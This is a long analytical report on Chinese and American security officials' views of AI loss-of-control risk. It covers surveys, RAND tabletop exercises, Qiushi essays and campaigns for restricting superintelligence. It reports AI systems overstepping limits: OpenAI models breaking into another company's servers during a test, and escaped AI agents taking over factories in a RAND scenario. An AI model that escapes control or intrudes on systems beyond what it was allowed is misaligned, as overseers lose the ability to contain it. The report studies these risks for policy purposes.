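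Purchasing notices give a better idea of military use. In 2025 Reuters found about a dozen PLA tenders that mentioned DeepSeek, one of China's leading AI companies. The PLA may often need no help from the developer, because DeepSeek and Alibaba have published many of their models for anyone to download. A downloaded model keeps running even if its developer objects to the war it is used in. The Pentagon has had to write contracts and threaten a supplier to get the same assurance. But foreign armies can download those models too, and the tenders don't show whether the PLA also gets better models that the companies haven't released.

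Chinese doctrine calls for more AI in war. A 2019 defence white paper described "intelligent warfare" as coming into view, and Chen's sixth risk reads like an argument for adopting it before rivals do. But Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University, in *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), reviewed dozens of articles by Chinese military writers and found worries about unreliable systems, poor data and machines that could escalate a crisis by mistake. Those articles were published before 2023, and AI has improved greatly since, so some of the doubts about reliability may have faded.

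The party's need for control conflicts with the army's need for speed. An AI system that helps a commander decide in seconds also leaves less time for a political superior to intervene, and the party has worked for decades to ensure that officers cannot act without it. The purges of recent years complicate this conflict. In January 2026 the defence ministry announced an investigation into Zhang Youxia, the most senior general. A leader who distrusts his officers might fear autonomous weapons because nobody can discipline them, or he might favour them because they would not conspire against him. Public sources don't establish which view Xi favours.

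### The planning agency and the Qiushi essay

Two statements in November 2026 went further than Chen had. On the 3rd, Wang Ruomeng, an official at the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, said China would speed up AI legislation. It would set safety standards for AI systems at every stage from development to use, according to the Chinese news site ifeng in *China Fits AI with a "Safety Valve"* (2026). Developers would have to manage risks better and disclose incidents and flaws. Wang also promised companies transition periods and "sandboxes", in which they could experiment under lighter rules.

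Standards that apply during development could cover even models that developers never release. But the standards don't exist yet, and the government has had a general AI law on its agenda since 2023. Wang's agency is also responsible for economic growth. Nothing in the announcement suggested that the standards would apply to the armed forces or limit how capable a model may become.

The second statement appeared on 16 November in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, in an essay titled *How to Respond to the Practical Challenges of Global AI Governance* (Qing Yuan, 2026). Most of the essay was conventional, but in one passage Qing Yuan wrote that frontier models already showed signs of breaking away from human constraints. During an "intelligence explosion", Qing Yuan added, AI might develop goals that differ from what people expect, which could even threaten human survival. Qing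 Yuan is probably a pseudonym, as is common in party journals.

In the same paragraph, the essay said that autonomous weapons were spreading, that command systems left less time for decisions, and that an algorithm's misjudgement could easily escalate a conflict. It proposed safety "red lines", systems for monitoring and emergency response, and keeping AI under human control at all times.

Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, called the essay's language on existential risk the strongest to appear in so authoritative an outlet. Jacques Thibodeau (jacquesthibs, 2026) reported that judgement in *Trump on superintelligence*, along with reasons for caution. Some readers may see the essay as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy. Some Chinese readers also understand the Chinese phrase for "intelligence explosion" as a "burst"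 of intelligence, without the runaway self-improvement that the English term implies. The essay also did not call for slowing down.

The text gives other grounds for doubt. Its main practical proposal was for countries to start with uncontroversial subjects, such as climate warnings and disaster relief, and build trust from there. Qing Yuan mentioned control of military AI mainly as an area where unnamed countries' export controls had made cooperation difficult. The warning about survival also served a diplomatic purpose, since it supported the claim that no country can manage AI alone at a time when China had just founded an international AI organisation in Shanghai.

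Still, the journal's website ran the passage again eleven days later in *What Practical Challenges Does Global AI Governance Face?* (Qiushi, 2026), so it was not one editor's mistake. In July the site had also carried Zhong Yan's *Who Takes the Blame for AI That May Escape Control?* (2026), a commentary on OpenAI models that broke into another company's servers during a test. Zhong reported a growing view that loss of control was a real risk, and blamed America's market-led approach for the incident, but wrote that the right response was certainly not to refuse to develop AI. The party's writers seem to have become steadily more willing to discuss the danger, but they still recommend governing AI better and continuing to build it.

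### Would China's security leaders accept limits?

Many Americans reason that the United States can slow AI development only if China does, and that China won't. Thompson (2026) set out this argument in *How China Thinks About AI* after hearing it repeatedly from people who admitted they were not experts on China. Jay Clayton and other American officials rely on a similar argument.

China has accepted several limits, so the claim that it would never accept any is literally false. Most of these limits have required its security agencies to give up very little.

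| Limit | China's record | Likely cost to its security agencies |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before a chatbot reaches the public | Compulsory in practice since 2023 | Very low, since models that the public never uses are exempt |
| Ban on fully autonomous weapons | In 2018 China supported a ban on using them, but not on developing them, and defined them very narrowly | Low |
| Human control over the use of nuclear weapons | Xi affirmed it with Joe Biden in November 2024 | Low, and neither side can check the other |
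| Safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI | Announced in November 2026 | Unknown until someone publishes them |
| Slower development of frontier models | No official offer | Possibly very high |

The nuclear statement is the best example involving the armed forces, since in 2021 the American commission on AI had recommended seeking exactly that commitment from China. The statement was a sentence in the record of a summit, with no means of enforcement. Two months earlier, at a conference in Seoul, China had declined to endorse a document with similar language that about 60 countries supported.

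It may now have a successor. Trump said on 20 November 2026, a day after meeting Xi in Shenzhen, that the two had agreed to "do some joint guardrails" for AI. His treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans should stay involved in military decisions. According to Thibodeau, China's short record of the meeting adds little detail, so for now the account of what Xi accepted comes mostly from the American side.

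The official Chinese response to Amodei's proposal to slow AI development was hostile. The foreign ministry called his essay "fearmongering", and the state-run Global Times called it a "Cold War script". However, Sheehan and Zhuang (2026), in *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?*, found that most of the criticism concerned what Amodei had written about China. Chinese officials could not easily welcome his plan because it began with tighter export controls on chips and action against Chinese companies that train their models on the output of American ones. These measures were meant to give American companies a big enough lead to slow down safely.

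Sheehan and Zhuang found scepticism about a slowdown in the wider Chinese technology and policy world, but not outright rejection. Some influential people expressed interest to them privately. This is evidence that the subject is open for discussion in Beijing. But Sheehan and Zhuang did not identify any of these people as security officials, and advisers who talk to foreign researchers are probably more sympathetic to cooperation than those who don't.

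State media have occasionally gone further. In February 2026 China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026) argued that it was "better to slow down a bit" and make AI safe than to rush into an irreversible danger. It added that countries with advanced AI had the greater duty to prevent reckless development. The newspaper is aimed mainly at foreigners, and the article did not require the PLA to give anything up, but it shows that a writer in China can recommend slowing down without breaking a party taboo.

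Chen's article suggests why his ministry might see some advantage in a pause. He believes that American models already threaten China's essential networks, and a pause would stop the next, more dangerous one. But a pause that began while American companies were ahead would preserve their lead, and Chen complained about that kind of advantage. Chinese negotiators would therefore probably ask for relief from chip controls as part of any agreement, which American security officials would find very hard to accept.

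Public evidence cannot show what Xi's generals tell him in private, whether Chen agrees with the *Qiushi* essay, or whether China would keep a promise to stop. Even if China signed an agreement, its compliance would remain uncertain, because the Soviet Union broke the biological weapons treaty it had signed. The PLA's silence does not prove that it opposes limits, since Chinese officers rarely argue about policy in public.

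China's choice of negotiators may reveal more than another essay would. The head of the foreign ministry's North American department led the Chinese side when China and the United States first held formal talks on AI, in Geneva in May 2024. In September 2026 Trump and Xi agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. If a senior officer from the Central Military Commission or one of Chen's deputies joined the dialogue, people who would have to carry out any limit on AI would at least be involved in discussing it.

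## What security officials say in surveys and crisis exercises

Serving officials in Washington and Beijing usually keep to their government's position in public. They may speak more freely when researchers promise them anonymity, or when they play a cabinet member in a simulated crisis. Researchers have recently used both methods, mostly with Americans.

### Who answered the 2026 survey

Between 30 April and 15 July 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, questioned 111 national security professionals about advanced AI. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reported that 87 per cent of them had worked for the American government or still did. Among those, the median length of service was ten years and the longest was 42. The group included former under secretaries, retired generals and former senior staff of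 the National Security Council.

About 93 per cent of respondents had dealt with AI policy, risk or strategy, and 55 per cent named technology or technology policy as an area of expertise. Of those with government experience, 47 per cent (about 45 people) had served in the Pentagon and 21 per cent (about 20 people) in the intelligence agencies. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Dozens of current, former officials see at least a 10% chance*, put Pentagon staff and veterans at nearly half of all respondents, but the true share was closer to 40 per cent. The results are a better guide to officials who specialise in AI than to the armed forces and intelligence agencies as a whole.

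The institute sent 350 invitations through its professional contacts and people whom earlier respondents suggested. It offered $150 for a questionnaire that took 30 to 50 minutes, and 16 people answered in an interview instead. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues warn that this method probably attracted too many people who think AI is an important policy issue. Those people may have been worried about AI, but enthusiasts for military AI would also have had a reason to take part. In the foreword, two supporters of the project wrote that the sample size would keep the group from being "overly biased in either direction", but a larger sample drawn from the same contacts would have had much the same bias.

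The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 pause letter, funded the survey and had an interest in alarming results, although the authors take sole responsibility for the analysis. Two of the four authors work for the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies predictions and helped to refine the questions. One of them, Bridget Williams, said at the launch that her organisation had previously found national security officials very difficult to reach (Mauro, 2026, *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*). That difficulty helps explain why there is so little to compare the results with.

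### How likely they thought loss of control was

Respondents' median guess for the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI) was 2032. The institute defined AGI as AI with human-level knowledge and intelligence in every field. Most respondents expected superintelligence to follow within ten years, but twenty thought it never would.

The institute also asked how likely AI was to operate outside human control within ten years. The median answer was 33 per cent, and the middle half of the answers ranged from 15 to 75 per cent. Still, 87 per cent of respondents put the chance at 10 per cent or more.

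The Institute for Security and Technology misreported this result in its own publicity. Its press release, *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), stated that 33 per cent of respondents expected loss of control within ten years. The figure was actually the median respondent's estimate of the probability, and a person who gives that estimate thinks loss of control will probably not happen. Mariami Tkeshelashvili, the lead author, went further at the launch and called respondents "very confident" that AI would escape human control in that time. A one-in-three chance of losing control is still worrying.

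The published report does not include the questionnaire, so it is also unclear how respondents understood the question. The press release describes AI that humans cannot bring back under control. Suppose a model breaks into another company's servers and its developer then stops it. A respondent who counted that as loss of control could reasonably give a much higher probability than one who was thinking of a permanent loss. Some of the disagreement may come from these different readings.

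Respondents thought a catastrophe was considerably less likely. The institute defined a catastrophe as an event in which AI causes more than 10 million deaths before 2050. About 40 per cent of respondents put the chance at 5 per cent or more, and 26 per cent put it at 10 per cent or more. A majority thought the chance of human extinction within 50 years was below 1 per cent. Many respondents must therefore have thought people could lose control of AI without a disaster on that scale.

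When respondents chose the three greatest AI threats to American security, 72 per cent included misuse by adversaries, for example to make biological or cyber weapons. Some 51 per cent chose disinformation, and 39 per cent chose humans gradually ceding agency to AI, a slow form of loss of control. Tulsi Gabbard had also stressed misuse in her March testimony, but the respondents gave loss of control more weight than she had.

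Respondents were evenly split on whether reliable signs would appear before AGI did, with 39 per cent confident and 39 per cent sceptical. None of the 42 people who answered extra questions on cybersecurity was highly confident that operators could regain control of an AI system that went beyond its task online. Nearly half of them said it would depend entirely on how people had built and set up the system.

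Small differences between these percentages mean little. Every respondent saw the answer options in the same order, which can favour those near the top. When the institute asked for early, middle and late dates for AGI and superintelligence, 19 of the 111 respondents gave at least one set in an impossible order. The researchers corrected two of these and discarded the early and late dates in the other 17. Some respondents probably hurried or were not used to expressing uncertainty as numbers.

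The survey began soon after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos and ended days before OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Tkeshelashvili was sure that the summer's incidents would have influenced the answers. That is likely, but only a second survey could show by how much. The respondents had also not yet heard Dario Amodei propose a slowdown or Jay Clayton reject one.

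### How the comparison with each person's limit works

In the survey's most quoted result, 61 per cent of respondents rated the risk of catastrophe at or above the level they were willing to accept. The Institute for Security and Technology's *IST launches the AI Risk Barometer project* calls this kind of number a "Compton Constant". The idea came from Arthur Compton, a physicist who in 1942 had to consider the odds that the first atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere and decide whether to continue.

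The calculation compares each person's estimate of the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2050 with the highest chance they think society should accept in return for the economic and strategic benefits of leading in AI. Respondents picked a range for each. Three invented respondents show how the comparison works.

| Invented respondent | Estimated chance of catastrophe | Highest acceptable chance | How the survey counts the answers |
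|---|---|---|---|
| Retired general | 5 to 10 per cent | 1 to 5 per cent | Above the limit |
| Diplomat | 1 to 5 per cent | 1 to 5 per cent | At the limit |
| Intelligence analyst | 5 to 10 per cent | 10 to 20 per cent | Below the limit |

The general and the analyst think catastrophe equally likely, but only the general's estimate exceeds the risk he or she would accept. The comparison therefore measures whether people find the risk tolerable, not how great they think it is. The diplomat's answers are harder to interpret. Someone who privately thinks the risk is 2 per cent and would accept 4 per cent is below the limit, but the answer ranges are too broad to show it.

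Only 56 of the 111 respondents gave definite answers to both questions. About 25 of them (45 per cent) put the risk above their own limit, nine (16 per cent) put it in the same range and 22 (39 per cent) put it below. The 61 per cent combines the first two groups, 34 people in all. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues write in places that most experts put the risk above their own limit, which their figures do not support. The press release attributes the 61 per cent to "a majority of national security experts", but those 34 people were less than a third of all respondents. Many of the others may have been unsure, since 24 per cent would not name a limit.

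Someone whose risk estimate is well above their limit may still not want to slow down. The estimate covers catastrophes from any country's AI, while the limit is the risk they would accept in pursuing leadership. An official who expects terrorists or China to cause the catastrophe could find the risk intolerable and want American companies to move faster to defend against it.

Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general who led the Pentagon's early work on the Maven image-recognition system, wrote the foreword with Philip Reiner, the institute's chief executive. They called the results "not comforting" and advised AI companies to put resources into testing "rather than pouring resources into the capability race". Without testing, they argued, the world would learn of a loss of control only after it had happened. Following this advice would probably slow the leading laboratories,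 because people and computers used for testing cannot also train new models. But Shanahan and Reiner did not call for a pause or say companies should wait for the tests to catch up.

### Speed, safety and the missing question about a pause

None of the survey's published results concerns a pause in AI development. The nearest general question asked respondents to choose between speed and safety.

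| Preference | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Strongly prioritise speed | 2 per cent |
| Lean towards speed | 27 per cent |
| Balanced | 38 per cent |
| Lean towards safety | 20 per cent |
| Strongly prioritise safety | 12 per cent |

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues describe this as a slight tilt towards caution. More people favoured safety than speed, by 32 per cent to 29, a difference of three or four people. The better evidence of caution is that six times as many people strongly favoured safety as strongly favoured speed. But "prioritise safety" could mean anything from a longer test to a complete halt.

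The institute also asked which kind of AI developers should prioritise, according to how independently it acts and how many tasks it can do. Only 10 per cent of these officials chose general-purpose systems with high autonomy, which is roughly what the leading laboratories are trying to build. However, preferring a different priority is a much milder position than wanting to forbid this work.

Of the people who answered the cybersecurity questions, 85 per cent wanted oversight in place before AI agents reached advanced hacking capabilities. Many pause proposals rest on the same reasoning. But the published results don't show what respondents would do if the capabilities came before the oversight. More than nine in ten of the same group thought that AI agents could already find software flaws without human help, so in their view some of those capabilities already existed.

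Asked about the best way to regulate AI's cyber risks, 93 per cent of this group chose some kind of standard. Only 26 per cent preferred mandatory federal requirements across all sectors, while 36 per cent wanted a mixture of federal and sector rules and 31 per cent wanted standards for each sector. The press release overstated these results as support for "mandatory regulations".

The whole sample was firmer about particular uses of AI. Ninety-six per cent said that only humans should decide to use nuclear weapons, and 89 per cent opposed letting AI run nuclear command systems on its own. Smaller majorities supported bans on lethal weapons that act without human authorisation (56 per cent) and on AI in mass surveillance (52 per cent), which resemble the two conditions that Anthropic refused to drop. Most of these security specialists therefore did not support the Pentagon's position in that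 dispute on the uses themselves, though they might still have agreed with Pete Hegseth that a supplier should not set the rules.

Sixty-one per cent of respondents wanted the United States to pursue arms control agreements on AI-enabled weapons, and 10 per cent did not. Most of those who chose "other" gave conditional support, often because they doubted that anyone could enforce such an agreement. Respondents showed the same doubt when asked about preventing catastrophe. About three-quarters thought testing models would be effective, while 44 per cent thought so of international coordination, the lowest share for any measure. A pause that included China would depend heavily on international coordination.

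Respondents disagreed widely in their written comments. One complained that leaders had "focused too much on the risk", while others wanted to move resources into arms control even if the United States lost some capability. Many said the government could not independently check companies' claims. Cybersecurity Dive emphasised the resulting fear that companies would shape the rules. An official with that fear has a reason to distrust Anthropic's warnings as well as a rival's reassurances.

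To be useful, a survey question about a pause would need to specify who else was stopping. Many officials who would reject a pause by the United States alone might accept a verified one with China, and average responses to a vague question would not show this difference. It would also help to ask serving and former officials separately, because only serving officials can currently act on their views. The survey's published results combine the two groups.

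### RAND's game about AI that escapes

Exercises require participants to make recommendations. RAND, an American research organisation that has long worked for the Pentagon, runs a series of two-hour games called "Day After AGI". In each, 10 to 16 players act as the cabinet-level Principals Committee, while a facilitator plays the national security adviser. The players receive intelligence about an AI crisis, discuss what to tell the president, and then learn that the crisis has changed, usually for the worse.

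Rich Girven of RAND wrote in October 2025 that the team had played nine scenarios a total of 52 times, and that its goal was "not prediction but preparedness". RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI says it has now run hundreds of simulations. Its philanthropic donors include Jaan Tallinn, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute. RAND says donors have no influence over its findings.

RAND played the scenario closest to loss of control four times, starting in spring 2025. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a huge cyberattack on robots, drones, driverless vehicles, and water and power systems. It kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later, players learn that AI agents are acting without human direction. The agents have spread around the world and begun to take over factories,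 and they do not explain their goals.

Current or former officials filled only 17 of the 50 places in the four games, and 11 of those 17 were in the last game. Researchers from RAND and elsewhere filled the other 33. The third game had one official among its 12 players. Findings shared by all four groups are therefore stronger evidence about officials than findings from only one or two.

In the first round, the players' response depended on whom they blamed. They wanted to prepare for war around Taiwan if China had attacked, but they wanted China's help to lock down networks quickly if an AI agent had escaped. They could hardly do both, so they asked for faster ways to trace an attack. In a real loss of control, a wrong first guess might drive away the country whose help a government needed most. All four groups wanted officials to set up a private channel to Beijing before a crisis.

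All four groups of players wanted to switch off infected machines and cut essential services off from the attack. But they doubted that the government knew which machines were vulnerable or could reach all the companies that ran them, some of which were abroad. They also worried that a broad shutdown would harm people who relied on those systems. In the second round, they considered attacking the AI itself, with options ranging from isolating one data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics over a wide area.

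Smith and colleagues do not report anyone proposing a pause in developing new AI. In every game, at least some players wanted a plan to keep AI research going during the attack so that the country could build better cyber defences. They thought they would need AI to fight the enemy even when the enemy was an AI system that nobody controlled.

The games are weak evidence about how officials would treat a pause proposal in calmer times. Players had two hours and were dealing with software that had already escaped, so a halt to training would not have brought it back under control. RAND also gave them courses of action to discuss, which probably influenced the ideas they came up with. The games show much more clearly that "shutting down AI" can mean switching off running systems while laboratories continue to develop new ones.

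### When the crisis is a race or a new weapon

A second RAND game was more relevant to the argument about slowing down. In Predd, Chessen and Smith's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (2025), players learn that China has begun a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within 12 months. Then an American company claims to have reached it already and asks the US government for help. RAND ran this game six times.

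Players who were more afraid of falling behind China wanted to hinder Chinese progress or speed up American work, while those who were more afraid for humanity's safety were willing to give up some of the American advantage to reach an understanding with Beijing. Players who thought the first country to build AGI would gain a lasting lead were also more willing to take steps that could destabilise relations with China.

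Clayton and Amodei disagreed along similar lines in September 2026, as the Joint Chiefs and Oppenheimer's majority had over the hydrogen bomb. The game suggests that an argument about AI safety alone would not persuade many players in the first camp, who would also need a reason to believe that coming second, or arriving together, was survivable. RAND's summary does not give the number of players on each side, so it does not show which view is more common.

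*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes a game about biological weapons that RAND ran ten times with 119 officials, analysts and other specialists. In the game, a pandemic starts when someone accidentally releases a virus designed with AI, while governments and other groups race to make similar weapons. Players debated whether to restrict AI models or go after the people likely to misuse them. Their highest priority was better surveillance to detect outbreaks early, which would be valuable whether or not anyone restricted the models.

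### European officials and a model they had paid for

*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. RAND's European branch developed the exercises with Britain's AI Security Institute and Mila, a Canadian research institute. In each country, 15 to 20 officials played members of the cabinet. Their situation differed from the usual one in American games, where players run a powerful government with the leading AI companies on its own soil.

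In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional AI model, for large-scale cyberattacks. The players' government had publicly backed and funded the model's developer. Proposals for protecting essential services included restricting access to the model, but acting against the company would mean admitting a failure and damaging a national asset. The players also could not independently judge the danger and had to rely on what the developer chose to tell them.

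In the second round, a competitor released a model that was just as capable, had few safeguards and was free to download. Any influence the players had over FlowGPT's developer was then of little use. Supporters of a pause can argue that this is why governments should act before such a model exists. Opponents can reply that restricting one company achieves little if another is only slightly behind. Both are right about the scenario, but they disagree about whether governments could restrain the second company in time.

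Officials wanted agreed thresholds for declaring a crisis, because without them they spent their time debating what they were facing. They also saw public funding and purchasing as a way to make developers share more information. The Pentagon used the same kind of leverage against Anthropic in an effort to remove restrictions.

| Exercise | Players | Closest they came to stopping or slowing AI |
|---|---|---|
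| Escaped AI agents (Smith and colleagues) | 17 current or former officials and 33 researchers, over four games | All groups wanted to shut down infected systems; some wanted AI research to continue for defence |
| Race to AGI (Predd and colleagues) | Six groups | Some would give up part of the American lead for an understanding with China |
| AI-designed virus (Shenk and colleagues) | 119 officials, analysts and specialists, over ten games | They debated restricting models or pursuing the people who might misuse them |
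| Criminal misuse in Europe (Shamir and colleagues) | 15 to 20 senior officials in each of three countries | Some proposals would restrict access to one model |

### From private views to official decisions

A survey can reveal worries that officials don't express at work, and a crisis game can show what information they would ask for and which tools they would lack. But campaigners can't tell from either how an agency would respond to a real proposal. The survey respondents did not have to defend their answers to a minister, and the players could cut off a data centre without facing its owner in court or explaining to Congress why a hospital had lost its records.

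The games also spare players the difficult task of deciding whether a reported crisis is real. A RAND briefer tells them that AI agents have escaped, whereas real officials might have to rely on the word of the company responsible. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* describes an exercise that left more uncertainty, with ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at an AI laboratory and signs of foreign interference.

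Players may also act out what they think a defence secretary would say. RAND asks them to represent their department's interests but does not bind them to any real official's views. Representing a department makes the discussion more realistic in one respect, since real secretaries do the same. But it also makes it hard to tell whether a player who called for an aggressive response believed in it or was playing the role.

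Official policy can be very different from what individual officials think. The Pentagon stated in its January 2026 strategy that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Someone who helped carry out that strategy could also have said in the survey that AI had a one-in-three chance of escaping human control. This would not necessarily be dishonest, because officials carry out decisions that others have made. In 1950 David Lilienthal signed the recommendation to go ahead with the hydrogen bomb while still doubting it.

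Some retired officials have signed public appeals, but according to the press release, the concern in the anonymous answers had not led to broad public calls for regulation. Serving officers have good reason to stay silent, since speaking out can endanger a security clearance and a career, as Oppenheimer's case showed. Silence may also mean that the concern is not very strong. The survey recorded how likely respondents thought a catastrophe was, but not what they would give up to prevent one.

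Officials may also wait for someone else to move first. The Institute for Security and Technology's *annual report 2025* describes an exercise in which AI company leaders sat opposite former senior officials. As the crisis worsened, the company leaders looked to the officials to act decisively with the AI tools available, and the officials replied that the companies were the experts and the tools were untrustworthy.

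## How campaigners have put the case for restriction to security officials

Campaigners have used different arguments to persuade security officials, or the politicians who direct them, to restrict advanced AI. Some have warned that it could kill everyone. Others have argued that rival states will sabotage each other's most ambitious AI projects and should plan for it. A research institute has drafted a treaty that would halt development and have intelligence agencies do much of the enforcement.

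### Public warnings and the former officials who backed them

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute released its Statement on Superintelligence, which called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. The institute reported that almost 65,000 people had signed by the end of the month, and its list of open letters showed about 134,000 signatures by mid-2026.

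The institute's press release, *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, highlighted Mike Mullen, a retired admiral who chaired the Joint Chiefs of Staff under George W. Bush and Barack Obama. CyberScoop also highlighted Susan Rice, Obama's former national security adviser. Few people could dismiss a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs as hostile to the armed forces. But Mullen retired in 2011, long before today's models existed, so his signature probably reflects his view of the public argument rather than secret knowledge of AI.

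The statement contained no request to any particular office and did not specify who would enforce the prohibition or what would happen to a country that refused to join. This vagueness helped Rice and Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, to sign the same text, but an official who wanted to act on it would have had to work out the policy alone. Don Beyer, a serving congressman, was milder than the statement in a comment that appears in Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, writing that developers and policymakers "must consider the potential danger".

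No serving security official was among the prominent signatories, and eight months later NSPM-11 took American policy in the opposite direction.

The statement followed a book published that September, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit. They argued that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would cause human extinction, whoever built it, so a country would gain nothing by winning the race to build one.

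Several former officials read advance copies of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and endorsed it. Jon Wolfsthal, a former senior director for arms control at the National Security Council, called the case "compelling" and wrote that governments must take collective action, according to *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?* on the book's website. R.P. Eddy, a former director at the council, told readers to "demand the guardrails", as quoted in MIRI's *New Endorsements for "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*.

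Jack Shanahan, the retired general who later co-wrote the foreword to the 2026 survey of security professionals, was more guarded. He was sceptical that AI's current course would lead to extinction, though he allowed that this might be a failure of imagination, and he thought the book's proposals deserved "serious consideration". He endorsed a discussion of safeguards, and campaigners who count him as a believer in the book's thesis overstate his position. Publishers print favourable replies, so the list of endorsements doesn't show how many officials read the book and disagreed.

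Soares also took the argument to a foreign policy audience. In Bateman and Soares's *Will AI Kill Us All?* (2025), a Carnegie Endowment podcast, he called on the United States, China and other countries to band together to stop superintelligence, but none of them took up the request.

### Briefing British politicians

From late 2024, staff at ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns in Britain and several other countries, contacted British legislators, usually without an introduction. They briefed each legislator in person about the risk of extinction from AI, then asked them to support binding regulation in public. By 5 May 2026 the campaign had 125 supporters, according to *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*. Ninety-three sat at Westminster and the rest in the legislatures of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland.

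ControlAI got those signatures in only about 160 meetings, but politicians with no interest in the subject had probably declined to meet, and signing committed nobody to vote for anything. About half of the Westminster supporters sat in the House of Commons, where they made up roughly 7 per cent of members. Andrea Miotti, ControlAI's founder, said in December 2025 that most lawmakers still had not heard about superintelligence and its dangers, according to California Insider's *More than 100 UK lawmakers back call for regulations on advanced AI*. Many signatories therefore probably heard the case for restriction before the case against it.

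ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* says that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security". It asks the British government to introduce the binding regulation of powerful AI that it had promised. ControlAI itself wants nobody anywhere to create superintelligence, but a legislator could sign the British statement without wanting a worldwide ban. The Canadian version does ask for a ban, under an international regime of "trust but verify", a phrase Ronald Reagan made famous in arms control talks with Moscow.

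The campaign's best-known supporter from the security world is Des Browne, a Labour peer who was defence secretary from 2006 to 2008. CARE, a British Christian charity, quoted him in December 2025 as saying that superintelligent AI would be "the most perilous technological development" since humans became able to wage nuclear war. In the same report, Zac Goldsmith, a former environment minister, called for an international agreement to prohibit superintelligence until people understood how to contain it.

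ControlAI also briefed the prime minister's office and gave it a complete draft bill. But in July 2026 the campaign was still asking the government to formally recognise superintelligence as a security threat, when Ahmed (2026) interviewed Luciana Berger, the Labour peer leading the campaign, for *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* By then the new prime minister had appointed an AI minister who attended cabinet, so AI had become more important within government but was not more restricted.

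Berger told Ahmed that success would mean recognition of the threat, with safeguards, as well as "serious and significant investment" in British AI, because Britain relied entirely on American and Chinese models. A minister could agree to the investment, which would pay for more AI, and postpone the recognition and safeguards.

No serving defence minister or intelligence chief has publicly joined the campaign. There is no evidence that ControlAI's briefings prompted Ken McCallum's warning about autonomous AI.

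### Why it matters that the supporters have retired

Mullen, Rice, Wolfsthal, Eddy, Shanahan and Browne had all left the security posts that made their names useful to campaigners. Browne can still vote in the House of Lords. The others can write, testify and call former colleagues, but they cannot order an intelligence assessment or commit an agency to a policy.

Campaigners are relying on retired officials, who can speak more easily but whose knowledge of classified work may be years out of date. An official who still sees the intelligence on China's laboratories can tell Mullen that things have changed, and Mullen may have no way to check.

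Six names are very few out of several decades of senior officials. They show that the warning can persuade, or at least interest, people with long experience of security work, but not that it persuades most of them. The anonymous survey is better evidence that others in the field share some of the worry.

### The argument that rivals will sabotage each other

In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang published the paper *Superintelligence Strategy*. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit. Schmidt had chaired the commission that in 2021 urged Washington to spend more on AI, and Wang was running Scale AI, a data company with Pentagon contracts. They wrote for people who see AI as a contest between states, and did not try to change that view.

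Campaigners argue that a country that alone possessed superintelligence could invent weapons faster than anyone else could respond, perhaps including defences that made other countries' nuclear missiles useless. Its rivals could not rely on a promise that it would use this power peacefully. They would be no safer if the country lost control of the superintelligence, which would then threaten them too. A government that saw a rival getting close would therefore have good reason to stop the project, whether it expected the project to succeed or to go wrong.

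It would also have the means to sabotage a rival's AI project. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a defence of the paper, points out that frontier AI depends on a fragile supply of chips and on data centres too large and hot to bury easily. Security at most laboratories is poor. An attacker could start by secretly spoiling a training run, move on to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, bomb the data centre. If every government knows that its rivals can do this, none should dare to bid for dominance. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang called this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM).

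The name echoes mutual assured destruction, under which nuclear powers hold back because the victim of an attack could still retaliate. MAIM depends instead on attacking first, before the rival's project is complete. To make this less dangerous, the paper proposed that governments tell each other which projects would provoke an attack, agree on a series of gradually stronger responses, build data centres far from cities, and eventually let inspectors in. It also recommended that the United States stay competitive in AI and keep advanced chips away from dangerous groups.

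A general could accept the proposal without believing that AI is likely to escape control. Spies already watch foreign laboratories, and military hackers prepare to attack foreign computers. The proposal also would not require the United States to stop most AI development. It would mainly deter an "intelligence recursion", the paper's term for the fully automated self-improvement that later worried Dario Amodei and other executives.

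The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the advocacy arm of the Center for AI Safety, urged policymakers to "put this strategy into action". Hendrycks also explained the strategy to Lawfare, a publication on national security law. *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a TIME essay accompanying the paper, described a country on the verge of superintelligence as a national security emergency for its rivals.

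### Seeing the danger and choosing when to act

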